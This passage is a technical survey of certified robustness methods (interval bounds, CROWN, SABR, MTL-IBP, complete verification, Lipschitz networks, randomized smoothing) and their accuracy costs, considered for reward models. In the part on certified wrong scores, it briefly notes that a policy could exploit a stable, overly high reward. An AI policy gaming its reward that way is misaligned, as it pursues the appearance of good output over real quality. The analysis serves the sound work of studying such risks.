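Certified training makes the intervals narrow by including them in the loss. Ideally, training would minimise the largest loss anywhere in the ball, but computing that maximum exactly is impractical. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the maximum. IBP supplies an upper bound: take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and compute the usual loss on those scores. Gowal and colleagues combine it with the ordinary loss:

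L = κ · (loss on clean scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on worst-case scores)

They start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lower κ to 1/2 and raise ε to the target radius or somewhat beyond. The change must be gradual because an untrained network's intervals are so wide that training on them alone often diverges, as Zhang and colleagues found. The final value of κ sets the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

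IBP training makes the intervals much tighter. Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.007 in a small CIFAR-10 network after adversarial training at ε = 8/255, and 0.977 after IBP training. But tight intervals restrict what the network can compute. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if all paths between any given input and output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. When IBP is exact and the network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its combined weight matrix can be chosen freely. Mao and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this restriction.

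### Why the loosest bound often trains best

Tighter bounds than IBP's existed before IBP became the standard training method. One of them, CROWN, tracks how units depend on each other. A ReLU whose input interval lies on one side of zero is exactly linear, since it either passes its input on or returns 0. If the interval [l, u] includes both signs, the unit is called unstable, and CROWN bounds it between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower one has slope 0 or 1, whichever fits better. CROWN then works backwards from the output, substituting these lines until it has an expression in the original input. In the example with ε = 0.3, that expression is x − x + 0.5, so the bound is exactly 0.5.

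Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training on a tighter bound can produce fewer certificates. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, a network trained and certified with IBP earned certificates on 86.8% of test images, against 70.2% for the same network trained and certified with CROWN, a tighter bound. They also proved that, with a perfect training algorithm, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse. They therefore attribute the result to tighter bounds being harder to optimise.

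One reason is that some of these bounds change abruptly as the weights change. An example is the score ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight being trained. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible score is 1, and IBP gives this value. CROWN also gives 1 while w is at most 0, but once w is slightly positive, its lower line switches to slope 1 and the bound drops almost to 0. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which doesn't reflect this drop.

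Even a bound without jumps can be hard to optimize. IBP's output bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. For CROWN and a related method, they are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth, which gives gradient descent more places to get stuck. Jovanović and colleagues found that deliberately widening IBP's intervals lowered certified accuracy, so looseness itself doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest a different cause, that training on tighter linear bounds restrains the weights too much at large radii. The two explanations are compatible, and neither rules out using a tighter bound for part of training.

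CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses IBP for the intermediate layers and works backwards only from the final outputs, whereas full CROWN needs a backward calculation for every unit in every layer. The computation CROWN-IBP adds to plain IBP therefore grows with the number of outputs, and a reward model has only one. At large radii, training begins with the tighter CROWN-IBP bound, which makes the early stages more stable, and gradually switches to plain IBP.

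Later methods train on a loss that is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduces SABR, which runs an attack to find a high-loss point in the ball and applies IBP only to a small box of half-width λε around it. With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. When more of a ReLU layer's inputs are negative than positive, the average interval leaving the layer grows faster than the interval entering it, so shrinking the box shrinks the average output interval by a larger factor.

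MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, is simpler still:

L = (1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (IBP worst-case loss)

De Palma and colleagues found that it was important to be able to tune α between the two extremes, and that the value that best approximated the true worst-case loss did not always give the best network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) keeps the IBP term but changes the attack term, so that the network learns to match the output of an adversarially trained teacher instead of the label.

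A low SABR or MTL-IBP loss does not certify robustness, because either loss can be lower than the true maximum loss over the perturbation ball. Certification requires running a verifier that covers the whole ball after training.

The newer methods also help less than their papers suggest. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same search budget. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR generally gave the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the strongest certificates. At 8/255 all four performed similarly, including plain IBP from 2018. For comparability, they followed the field's common practice of tuning on the test set, which they criticise and found to inflate results.

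### Complete verification

When IBP or CROWN fails to certify an image, a complete verifier can determine whether the network is robust at that image, given enough time. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

The usual method is branch and bound, which splits the problem at unstable units:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin, for example with CROWN. If it is positive, this case is finished.
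2. Run an attack. If it finds an input with a different answer, the network is not robust and the search ends.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU and consider separately the inputs that make it active and those that make it inactive. Repeat the procedure for each.

In the two-unit example with ε = 2, x ranges from −1 to 3, so both units are unstable. Both simple methods fail to certify the example because their lower bounds on y are too low, at −2.5 for IBP and −0.5 for CROWN. Splitting on the sign of x gives y = x − x + 0.5 when x is positive and y = 0 − 0 + 0.5 when x is negative. Since y is 0.5 in both cases, the certificate holds.

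Each split can double the number of cases, so k unstable units produce up to 2ᵏ cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers rely on heuristics to discard cases early, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that scalability depends on which unit the verifier splits next. Certified training makes the search easier because it leaves few units unstable.

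Exhaustive search can find errors that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show an example in which an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, limited to a ball of radius ε = 0.1, failed to make a network misclassify a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a perturbed image that the network classified as a two.

Verification takes considerable time even for small networks. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change how the methods compared. De Palma and colleagues report that complete verifiers have progressed from networks with hundreds of units to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Large reward models have billions of weights, and they use attention as well as linear layers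 and ReLUs.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A third approach limits how fast the output can change, by making the whole network K-Lipschitz. For a reward model r, this means

|r(x') − r(x)| ≤ K · ‖x' − x‖₂

For a classifier whose margin is K-Lipschitz, the certified radius is margin/K. For the earlier linear classifier, K is 5 and the formula gives the true ℓ2 radius of 4. Salman and colleagues' bound for smoothing uses the same principle, with K = 1/σ for the transformed score. When two responses are scored separately, the preferred one keeps the higher score as long as each moves by less than the score gap divided by 2K. With K = 1 and a gap of 2 points, each can move by any distance below 1.

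The simplest way to bound a network's K is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the product can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has K = 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true K is 1. The certified radius would then be a quarter of the radius computed from the true K.

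Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any distances, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and stacking orthogonal layers keeps the constant at 1. Activation functions such as ReLU never increase distances, so the whole network has a K of at most 1.

Training is harder because an ordinary gradient step makes the matrix slightly non-orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead multiply the matrix by a small rotation at each step. They approximate the rotation with a short power series and correct the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, they shift some values sideways or up and down, which also preserves distances. Their image classifiers have one to two billion weights, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most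 32 million.

Hu and colleagues left out attention because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Attention replaces each token's value with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of the tokens' values. Suppose three tokens have values x, M and −M, and the first token weights each token in proportion to e raised to the product of their two values. When x is 0, the first token's output changes (2M² + 1)/3 times as fast as x. That is 67 times as fast for M = 10 and 6,667 times for M = 100, so no single K covers every input. Limiting the size of the values would make K finite, but K could still be too large to give a useful radius. This is a serious obstacle for reward models because they usually start as language models built on attention.

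### Choosing a method

| | Randomized smoothing | Interval bounds | Lipschitz networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| Guarantee | correct with a stated probability | deterministic | deterministic |
| Network | any, if it copes with noise | trained to keep the intervals narrow | built only from layers with known constants |
| Cost of a certificate | thousands of runs | about two runs, or a long search by a complete verifier | one run |

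The norm often determines which certification method to use. An ℓ2 radius must be divided by √d to give an ℓ∞ radius, so interval bounds work better when every input value may change a little. For ℓ2 changes, the options are smoothing and a Lipschitz network.

"Deterministic" in the table refers to exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and the rounding error could erase a small enough margin. Xie and Alanwar state their certificates for the exact network and recheck most of them, counting every rounding error against the certificate. Their guarantee does not cover a deployed network that uses ordinary 32-bit numbers.

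A developer who already has a large reward model built on attention can realistically use only smoothing, with noise added to the vectors that represent the words. Interval bounds would require retraining at a scale well beyond the networks in these experiments. A Lipschitz network would have to be built from scratch without attention, but it would need less calculation during reinforcement learning. Its constant K limits how fast the score can change at any input, so once the developer knows K, the same bound covers every response the policy produces. Smoothing and interval bounds need a new calculation for each response.

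## What the certificates cost in accuracy and how large they are

In 2019, randomized smoothing certified correct answers for 37% of ImageNet test photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and by 2025 it certified about 64%. This radius is small, because brightening every pixel of such a photograph by one level out of 255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, which is outside the ball. Interval training usually targets an ℓ∞ ball instead, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255 has risen only from 32% to about 35% since 2018.

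### Reading a certified accuracy figure

The table gives the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues. Its last column is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of a model's correct answers that come with a certificate.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Correct answers with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 73% |
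| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 65% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 33% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 27% |

A change of ℓ2 length 1 can alter 1,000 pixels by 8 grey levels, which is about 2% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. Tripling the radius lets nine times as many pixels change by the same amount, because ℓ2 length is calculated from the squares of the changes. A radius of 3 therefore covers changes of 8 grey levels to about 9,000 pixels, or of 2 grey levels to every pixel in the photograph.

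At radius 1, the model fails to classify 43% of the photographs correctly even without an attack. It classifies another 20% correctly but can't certify them at that radius, though some of those may still be robust. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so even 12% is far above chance.

The four rows come from three models, because Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius. No single model achieves both 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. With 100,000 samples, the model with σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius of 1. The model with σ = 1 has a clean accuracy of 44%, so its certified accuracy can't exceed 44% at any radius. A developer has to choose the radius first and accept the clean accuracy that comes with it.

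The precision of these accuracies also depends on the number of test images. Cohen and colleagues tested certification on 500 ImageNet photographs, while Hedayatnia and colleagues, who reported the 64% in 2025, used 100. The 95% confidence intervals are 54% to 73% for that 64% and 21% to 39% for their 29% at radius 3. The corresponding intervals for 2019 are 33% to 41% and 9% to 15%, so sampling error cannot explain the improvement. It could explain smaller differences. The best earlier method in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison reached 59% at radius 1, five photographs fewer. Even if the two models differed only on those five photographs, chance alone would make all five favor the same model one time in 16. This uncertainty is separate from the 0.1% error rate of smoothing, which concerns whether an individual certificate is true.

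### ImageNet by smoothing and by Lipschitz networks

The next table compares the two families of methods. The 2022 rows use the diffusion denoiser of Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, with the figures that Hedayatnia and colleagues report for it.

| Method | Certified at radius 1 | Clean | Certified at radius 3 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | 37% | 57% | 12% | 44% |
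| Smoothing with a ready-made denoiser and classifier, 2022 | 54% | 73% | 13% | 59% |
| The same, with the classifier retrained on denoised images, 2022 | 59% | 76% | 22% | 67% |
| The same, retrained on the hardest noise, 2025 (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 64% | 79% | 29% | 68% |
| Lipschitz network, 2026 (Hu and colleagues) | 22.4% | 41.0% | – | – |

In the smoothing rows, clean and certified accuracy rise together from one method to the next. This is the best evidence that the accuracy loss in 2019 was partly due to weak early models and was not an unavoidable effect of smoothing. But the classifiers also changed. The 2019 model was a standard 50-layer network, whereas the 2025 system combines a newer classifier of 87 million weights with a denoiser of 552 million.

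The CIFAR-10 results separate these effects better because the smoothing methods compared there all use the same 110-layer classifier design. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues' method certifies 22% of the images, and the ready-made denoiser and classifier certify 23%. Retraining the classifier on denoised images raises this to 42.8%, and retraining it on the hardest noise raises it to 46.6%, so almost all of the gain comes from retraining. The ready-made pair also does little better at radius 3 on ImageNet, where it certifies 13%, compared with 12% in 2019. Someone who put a denoiser in front of a finished reward model might also see little improvement, and would then need to retrain the reward model on denoised inputs to get useful radii.

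The gains are also concentrated at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' 2019 adversarially trained smoothed classifier certifies 63.4%, slightly more than the 2025 method's 62.8%. On handwritten digits at the same radius, the 2025 method certifies 94.6%, less than the 98.2% certified by a 2021 method without a denoiser. The number of samples limits certification at large radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues draw 10,000 noisy copies per image, so with σ = 1 they can certify a radius of 3 only if no more than three copies get a different answer. More samples would probably raise their 29% somewhat.

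Lipschitz networks are much less accurate. The 22.4% in the table comes from a version of LipNeXt with two billion weights. An earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million weights reached 14.2%. Both results are well below what smoothing achieved in 2019. Researchers more often test these networks at a radius of 36/255, about 0.14, which is equivalent to changing one value by 36 grey levels. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that radius is 41.2%, and its clean accuracy is 57.0%.

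Hu and colleagues present LipNeXt as evidence that certified accuracy now improves with scale, as the accuracy of ordinary networks does. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network from about 64 million to one billion weights raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Certified accuracy rose by just under two percentage points per doubling on average. On all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one billion to two billion weights added 1.3 points. Adding layers helped only up to a point, and going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width changed certified accuracy from 26.9% to 26.8%.

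Adding training data can raise certified accuracy as much as adding weights. A network with 86 million weights, trained on additional images from a diffusion model, certifies 40.7% of ImageNet at 36/255, half a point less than a LipNeXt model with more than twenty times as many weights. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt's size without new data raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset. When they added generated images, the larger network's certified accuracy reached 54.9%. Larger networks therefore help when the training data grows with them. Human comparisons of responses cost more to collect than generated images, so a shortage of data might limit a certified reward model early.

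### CIFAR-10 by interval training

The table below compares plain IBP in 2018 with the four training methods that Kaulen and colleagues tuned in 2026. The accuracies for plain IBP are 100% minus the errors that Gowal and colleagues report, so their verified error of 67.96% at 8/255 becomes a certified accuracy of 32.0%. Kaulen and colleagues list two settings for each 2026 method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

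| Training method | Clean at 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 | Clean at 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 (Gowal and colleagues) | 49.5% | 32.0% | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| IBP, 2026 (Kaulen and colleagues) | 51.0% | 35.4% | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2026 | 52.5% | 34.4% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| SABR, 2026 | 54.9% | 35.0% | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 54.2% | 35.3% | 79.9% | 64.5% |

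At 2/255 the newer methods are clearly better than plain IBP in both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255 their clean accuracy is slightly higher, but none certifies more images than plain IBP. The four certified accuracies are within one point, and retraining the same network with a different random seed can change a result by about half a point, so even the order of the methods is uncertain. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. They found a similar plateau, at a much higher level, for handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, where all four methods certify 93% to 94% of images.

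Despite the plateau at 8/255, other results suggest that robust classification at this radius is not close to impossible. The most robust adversarially trained model in Bunzel's survey withstands a standard set of attacks on 75% of CIFAR-10 images, more than twice the proportion certified for any of these networks, although the 75% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

The low certified accuracy comes mainly from the network itself, not from loose proofs. When Gowal and colleagues attacked their own network at 8/255, it still classified 34.8% of the images correctly. They had certified 32.0%, so a perfect verifier could have added at most 2.8 points. The network is weak because interval training restricts what it can compute. Higher certified accuracy would require a more robust network that is still easy to verify.

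The 2026 figures are probably also somewhat too high, because tuning on the test set favours settings that happen to suit those images. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search, choosing the settings on a fifth of the training images and using the test set only for the final measurement. The resulting combinations of clean and certified accuracy were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from having less training data, if they excluded that fifth from the final training. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these networks perform on new images.

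Better tuning can also look like progress in the method. The original CROWN-IBP paper reported 71.5% clean and 54.0% certified accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues got 76.8% and 59.9% by tuning the same method better. They therefore recommend comparing methods by their Pareto fronts, the sets of settings for which neither clean nor certified accuracy can improve without the other getting worse. If a paper reports only one setting, readers can't tell whether a new method improved the whole front or only reached a different trade-off on the same front.

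### Accuracy, computation and architecture

The loss of accuracy is clearest in comparisons within one paper, where fewer other things differ. Gowal and colleagues trained the same architecture in different ways on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Clean accuracy was 51.2% after ordinary training but 16.0% after interval training for a radius of only 1/255, with 6.1% certified. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 83.3% after ordinary training, 70.2% after interval training for 2/255 and 49.5% for 8/255. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet falls from 57.0% to 41.0% when the training radius rises from 0.14 to 1. A similar loss in a reward model would mean many more wrong rankings of ordinary responses, and the policy would learn from those errors as well.

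Smoothing requires heavy computation for each certificate. Even a small CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds. Researchers therefore test smoothing on small samples, typically 1% of the ImageNet validation set according to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023). A Lipschitz network requires heavy computation during training instead. The largest LipNeXt model takes about 18 minutes for one pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors, and training requires many passes.

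For interval-trained networks, most of the computing time goes to the complete verifier that runs after training. At a radius of 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues' verifier took an average of 52 seconds per image for SABR networks, 47 for MTL-IBP and 7 for plain IBP. Verifying eleven SABR networks took about 1,590 hours, or roughly 145 hours per network for 10,000 small test images. The search for good training settings took another 227 hours. For MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, the search took 1,577 hours.

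The benefit of that verification time depends on the radius. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, a complete verifier raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 44.1% with interval bounds alone to 50.0%, but at 8/255 only from 31.6% to 32.0%. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. That advice suits reward models, since a developer might need certificates for millions of responses.

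The third drawback is a narrower choice of architecture. Smoothing imposes almost no restriction. Interval training has mostly produced small networks. Kaulen and colleagues' standard model has seven layers, and Gowal and colleagues' ImageNet model had 8 million weights. Lipschitz networks can be much larger, but they must be built from a limited set of parts. Hu and colleagues prove, for example, that if a convolution processes each channel of a picture separately, wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances, it can only shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign. It cannot blend neighbouring pixels as ordinary convolutions do. Mangal and colleagues describe a similar restriction on residual blocks, the shortcut connections that make deep networks trainable. A linear version has a tight Lipschitz bound but can express less than the usual nonlinear one. They also report that,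 by 2023, attention layers modified to have a Lipschitz bound had not outperformed basic convolutional networks.

Several studies that Mangal and colleagues cite find that robust models need more capacity than ordinary ones, so an architecture that is hard to enlarge also limits accuracy. LipNeXt was an attempt to make Lipschitz networks easier to enlarge, and its gains suggest that architecture accounted for part of the accuracy loss in earlier ones.

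### Whether the trade-off is fundamental

Mangal and colleagues dispute the view, found in many papers, that accuracy and robustness must conflict. They trace this view partly to a 2019 result by Tsipras and colleagues, who proved a trade-off for a simple problem in which the two classes follow overlapping Gaussian distributions. In that problem, two almost identical inputs can have different correct labels, so no classifier can be both accurate and constant around every input. Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness only makes sense where small changes don't alter the correct label. They therefore assume that any two inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart, which they say holds in standard image datasets.

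Under this assumption, a simple construction gives a classifier that is both accurate and easy to certify. Let A and B be the sets of all inputs of two classes that can ever occur, and let d(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest point of A. Classify x by the sign of

f(x) = ½ · ( d(x, B) − d(x, A) )

where positive means class A. Moving x by δ changes each distance by at most ‖δ‖, so f is 1-Lipschitz. At any point of A, the distance to A is 0 and the distance to B is at least 2ε, so f is at least ε. A Lipschitz check then certifies the answer at any radius below ε, and the same argument works for B with the sign reversed. The classifier makes no mistakes, and every answer has a certificate. Mangal and colleagues cite a stronger result by Leino, one of the coauthors: for data separated in this way, there is always a function for which the Lipschitz check gives the exact distance to the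 decision boundary.

Such a function is hard to learn because the construction uses every input that could ever occur, while a developer has only a training set. If the training examples replace A and B, the formula becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which generalises poorly to new photographs. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal function can exist without being practical to learn. They add that a typical piecewise linear network needs more capacity to approximate an ideal function than to be robust without being certifiable.

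Later experiments support a moderate version of their view. Hu and Fredrikson, two of the coauthors, later built LipNeXt, whose clean and certified accuracy at a fixed radius both rose with model size. The denoising results show the same joint improvement. So the losses measured in any given year are not a permanent limit. But within each method, a larger radius still lowers clean accuracy, and results for interval training at 8/255 have barely changed in eight years. An existence proof does not show how much data or computation it would take to close the remaining gap.

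For reward models, the assumption of separation is doubtful. Annotators sometimes disagree about the same pair of responses, which is why the Bradley-Terry model predicts a probability rather than a fixed answer. When two responses are almost equally good, a small edit to one of them can rightly reverse the preference. A reward model that had to keep the same preference under small edits to every such pair would get some comparisons wrong, however large it was. The argument against a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore applies only to comparisons with a clear winner, where small edits don't change which response is better.

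## Checking that the certified set matches what should not change the answer

A certificate proves that a model's answer stays the same throughout a perturbation set. This is desirable only if the correct answer stays the same there too. Write O(x) for the label that people would give to x. The same-answer assumption for a perturbation set S(x) is

O(x') = O(x) for every x' in S(x)

For photographs and small balls this is almost always true, but no certification method checks it. Smoothing and interval bounds use only the model and the ball. Researchers use O only when they compare the model's answer at the centre of the ball with the test label.

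### Constancy and correctness

Even where the assumption holds, the certified answer may be wrong, so a certificate at x cannot show whether someone has tampered with x. Cullen and colleagues state this as a theorem. Their constant classifier gives its one class a probability of 0.75, so with σ = 0.5 its certified radius is about 0.34 at every image. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right 10% of the time.

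Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but a deployed model has no labels to check against, so a successful adversarial example can also receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues suspect that these certificates tend to have smaller radii because adversarial examples lie near decision boundaries, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to rule out areas to search.

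A certificate does guarantee that an attack smaller than its radius hasn't changed the model's answer. If an attacker moves a clean picture by less than r and the model certifies the altered picture at radius r, the clean picture lies inside the certified ball and gets the same answer. Mangal and colleagues describe a model that tries to certify every input at radius r and abstains when it can't. When it answers such an altered picture, it gives the answer it would have given the clean one, even if that answer is wrong.

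A grader's wrong score can be certified in the same way. Suppose a smoothed reward model with σ = 0.5 gives a worthless output a score of 0.90. The bound for smoothed scores then guarantees a score between about 0.86 and 0.93 for everything within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1. The certificate is valid, but if those outputs are worthless too, every score in that range is far too high. This stability could even help a policy exploit the error, because anything within that distance would earn nearly the same reward.

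### Harmless changes outside the ball

Many changes that preserve a picture's meaning move it far outside the norm balls that have been certified. *TSS* (Li, Weber et al., 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a car, which still shows a car after a 10° rotation. It also reports that brightness changes of up to 40% of the pixel range cut an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to about 20%. Raising every value in a 224 by 224 photograph by 0.4 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 155, while the ImageNet certificates discussed so far cover distances only up to about 3.

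A larger ball would not solve this, because one large enough to include the brightness change would also include changes that replace the subject of the picture. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and a copy in which a pineapple has replaced the bird. The ℓ2 distance between the two images is 19, and random noise with the same ℓ2 norm is imperceptible.

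A better distance is also hard to find. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With an aligned distance and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify every image correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as the classification task. Similarly, a distance that reliably separated good outputs from bad ones would provide most of what someone needs to build a grader.

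### Different answers inside the ball

An ordinary adversarial example exploits oversensitivity: the model's answer changes even though the correct label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues study the opposite error, excessive invariance, in which the model keeps its answer when the correct label changes. A certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer everywhere in the ball. If that answer is right at the centre and the ball contains an image with a different correct label, the certificate also guarantees that the model gets that image wrong.

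They tested how often this happens with handwritten digits. For each test digit, a program found a training image of a different digit, rotated and shifted it slightly to line the two up, and used it to alter the test digit within an ℓ∞ ball. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

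| Largest change to a pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Altered by program | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% changed label | 26% changed label |
| 0.4 | 37% changed label | 88% changed label |

None of the unaltered digits changed label. The high figure for hand editing at 0.4 is less surprising given that the limit allows a white stroke to darken to 0.6 and the black background to brighten to 0.4, which removes four-fifths of the contrast.

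Zhang and colleagues, who developed CROWN-IBP, had certified a network as at least 87% accurate on digits at this radius. On the 100 digits altered by a program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original labels, which were no longer right for many of the altered digits.

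Kaulen and colleagues found 93% to 94% certified accuracy for digits at ε = 0.3. If the program's 21% is representative, at least 14% of digits have both a certificate and a differently labelled image inside the certified ball. For those digits, the certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the differently labelled image the wrong label.

Robust training made excessive invariance worse. Among the digits that changed label at 0.3, an ordinary network's predictions matched the new label 33% of the time, while those of a network trained adversarially for that radius never did. Tramèr and colleagues explain that standard test sets do not penalise this error, because they contain only clean, centred digits. A network can therefore rely on features that happen to predict the label in the dataset and that small changes cannot affect. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts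 an eight fairly well, and a change of 0.4 cannot push a fully black or white pixel past that threshold. Length could be such a feature for a reward model, since it often predicts annotators' choices and small edits barely alter it. Training for certificates might then increase the model's reliance on length.

For photographs, the usual certified radii are small enough to avoid most such errors. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255, four times the standard radius of 8/255, were enough to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. But they also cite an ImageNet cat that, with a change of only 16/255, took on the look of a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. The safe radius therefore depends on the picture and the list of classes.

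### Certificates for rotation, brightness and other named changes

One response is to certify the harmless changes directly. If φ(x, α) is the picture x after a transformation with setting α, such as an angle, the perturbation set becomes

S(x) = { φ(x, α) : α in A }

where A is a chosen range of settings. Li, Weber and colleagues smooth over α instead of the pixels. For brightness, the classifier votes on copies of the picture with randomly chosen brightness. Adding 0.1 and then 0.2 to every pixel is the same as adding 0.3, so the usual proof works with α in place of x. Since α is a single number, the penalty for high dimension disappears. They certified 70% of ImageNet test photographs for brightness changes of up to 40%.

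Rotation is harder because the turned picture has to fit back onto the pixel grid, so each pixel is filled in by averaging its neighbours. Rotating by 10° and then 20° therefore gives a slightly different picture from rotating by 30°. Li, Weber and colleagues deal with this by sampling many angles and calculating how far any other rotation in the range can be from the nearest sample. They then require an ℓ2 certificate larger than that distance at every sampled angle. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also uses an ℓ2 certificate to absorb this error. Certificates for rotation therefore still depend on norm balls, and they reduce accuracy more. For rotations of up to 30°, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 30.4% and clean accuracy was 46.2%.

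Interval-style methods can give deterministic certificates for the same changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, bound each pixel's value between two straight lines as the rotation angle varies, widen the gap to cover angles they did not sample, and pass the result to CROWN. Splitting the range of angles into smaller intervals tightens the bounds. Of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the network classified 74 correctly without rotation, and they certified 65 of those for rotations of up to 10°. They intend the method for runway detection for landing aircraft.

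All these methods require someone to name the transformation and its range in advance, and their guarantees cover only changes of that form. They also still assume that the correct answer stays the same across that range. A six turned through 180° is a nine, so the range of angles has to stop well short of that. Engineers can estimate how far an aircraft's camera might tilt, but a developer training a policy has no comparable list of the ways the policy's outputs might vary.

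### Perturbation sets learned from data

Fog and changing light do not reduce to a formula with one setting. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such changes from pairs of pictures, for example the same scene under two different lights. They train a generator g(z, x), a network that takes a picture x and a list of numbers z and returns an altered picture. The perturbation set is

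S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }

and smoothing adds its noise to z. The resulting certificate covers the generator's outputs. It says something about real fog only if every real foggy version of x is close to one of those outputs. Wong and Kolter prove that a low enough training loss limits this gap, and they found a small average gap on test images. However, a classifier can give the same answer for all the generator's outputs and a different one for a real photograph nearby, so a full guarantee would also have to cover the gap.

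A learned set can also be too large. At the full radius for lighting, an attack found worst cases with shadows dark enough to obscure objects, and it is doubtful whether a model should still give the same answer for them. The certificates did not extend to that radius. For a set of 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, including fog, snow and blur, the best model certified 39.4% of images at a radius that covered half the corrupted examples. At a radius that covered three-quarters, it certified none, partly because that would have required all 10,000 votes to agree.

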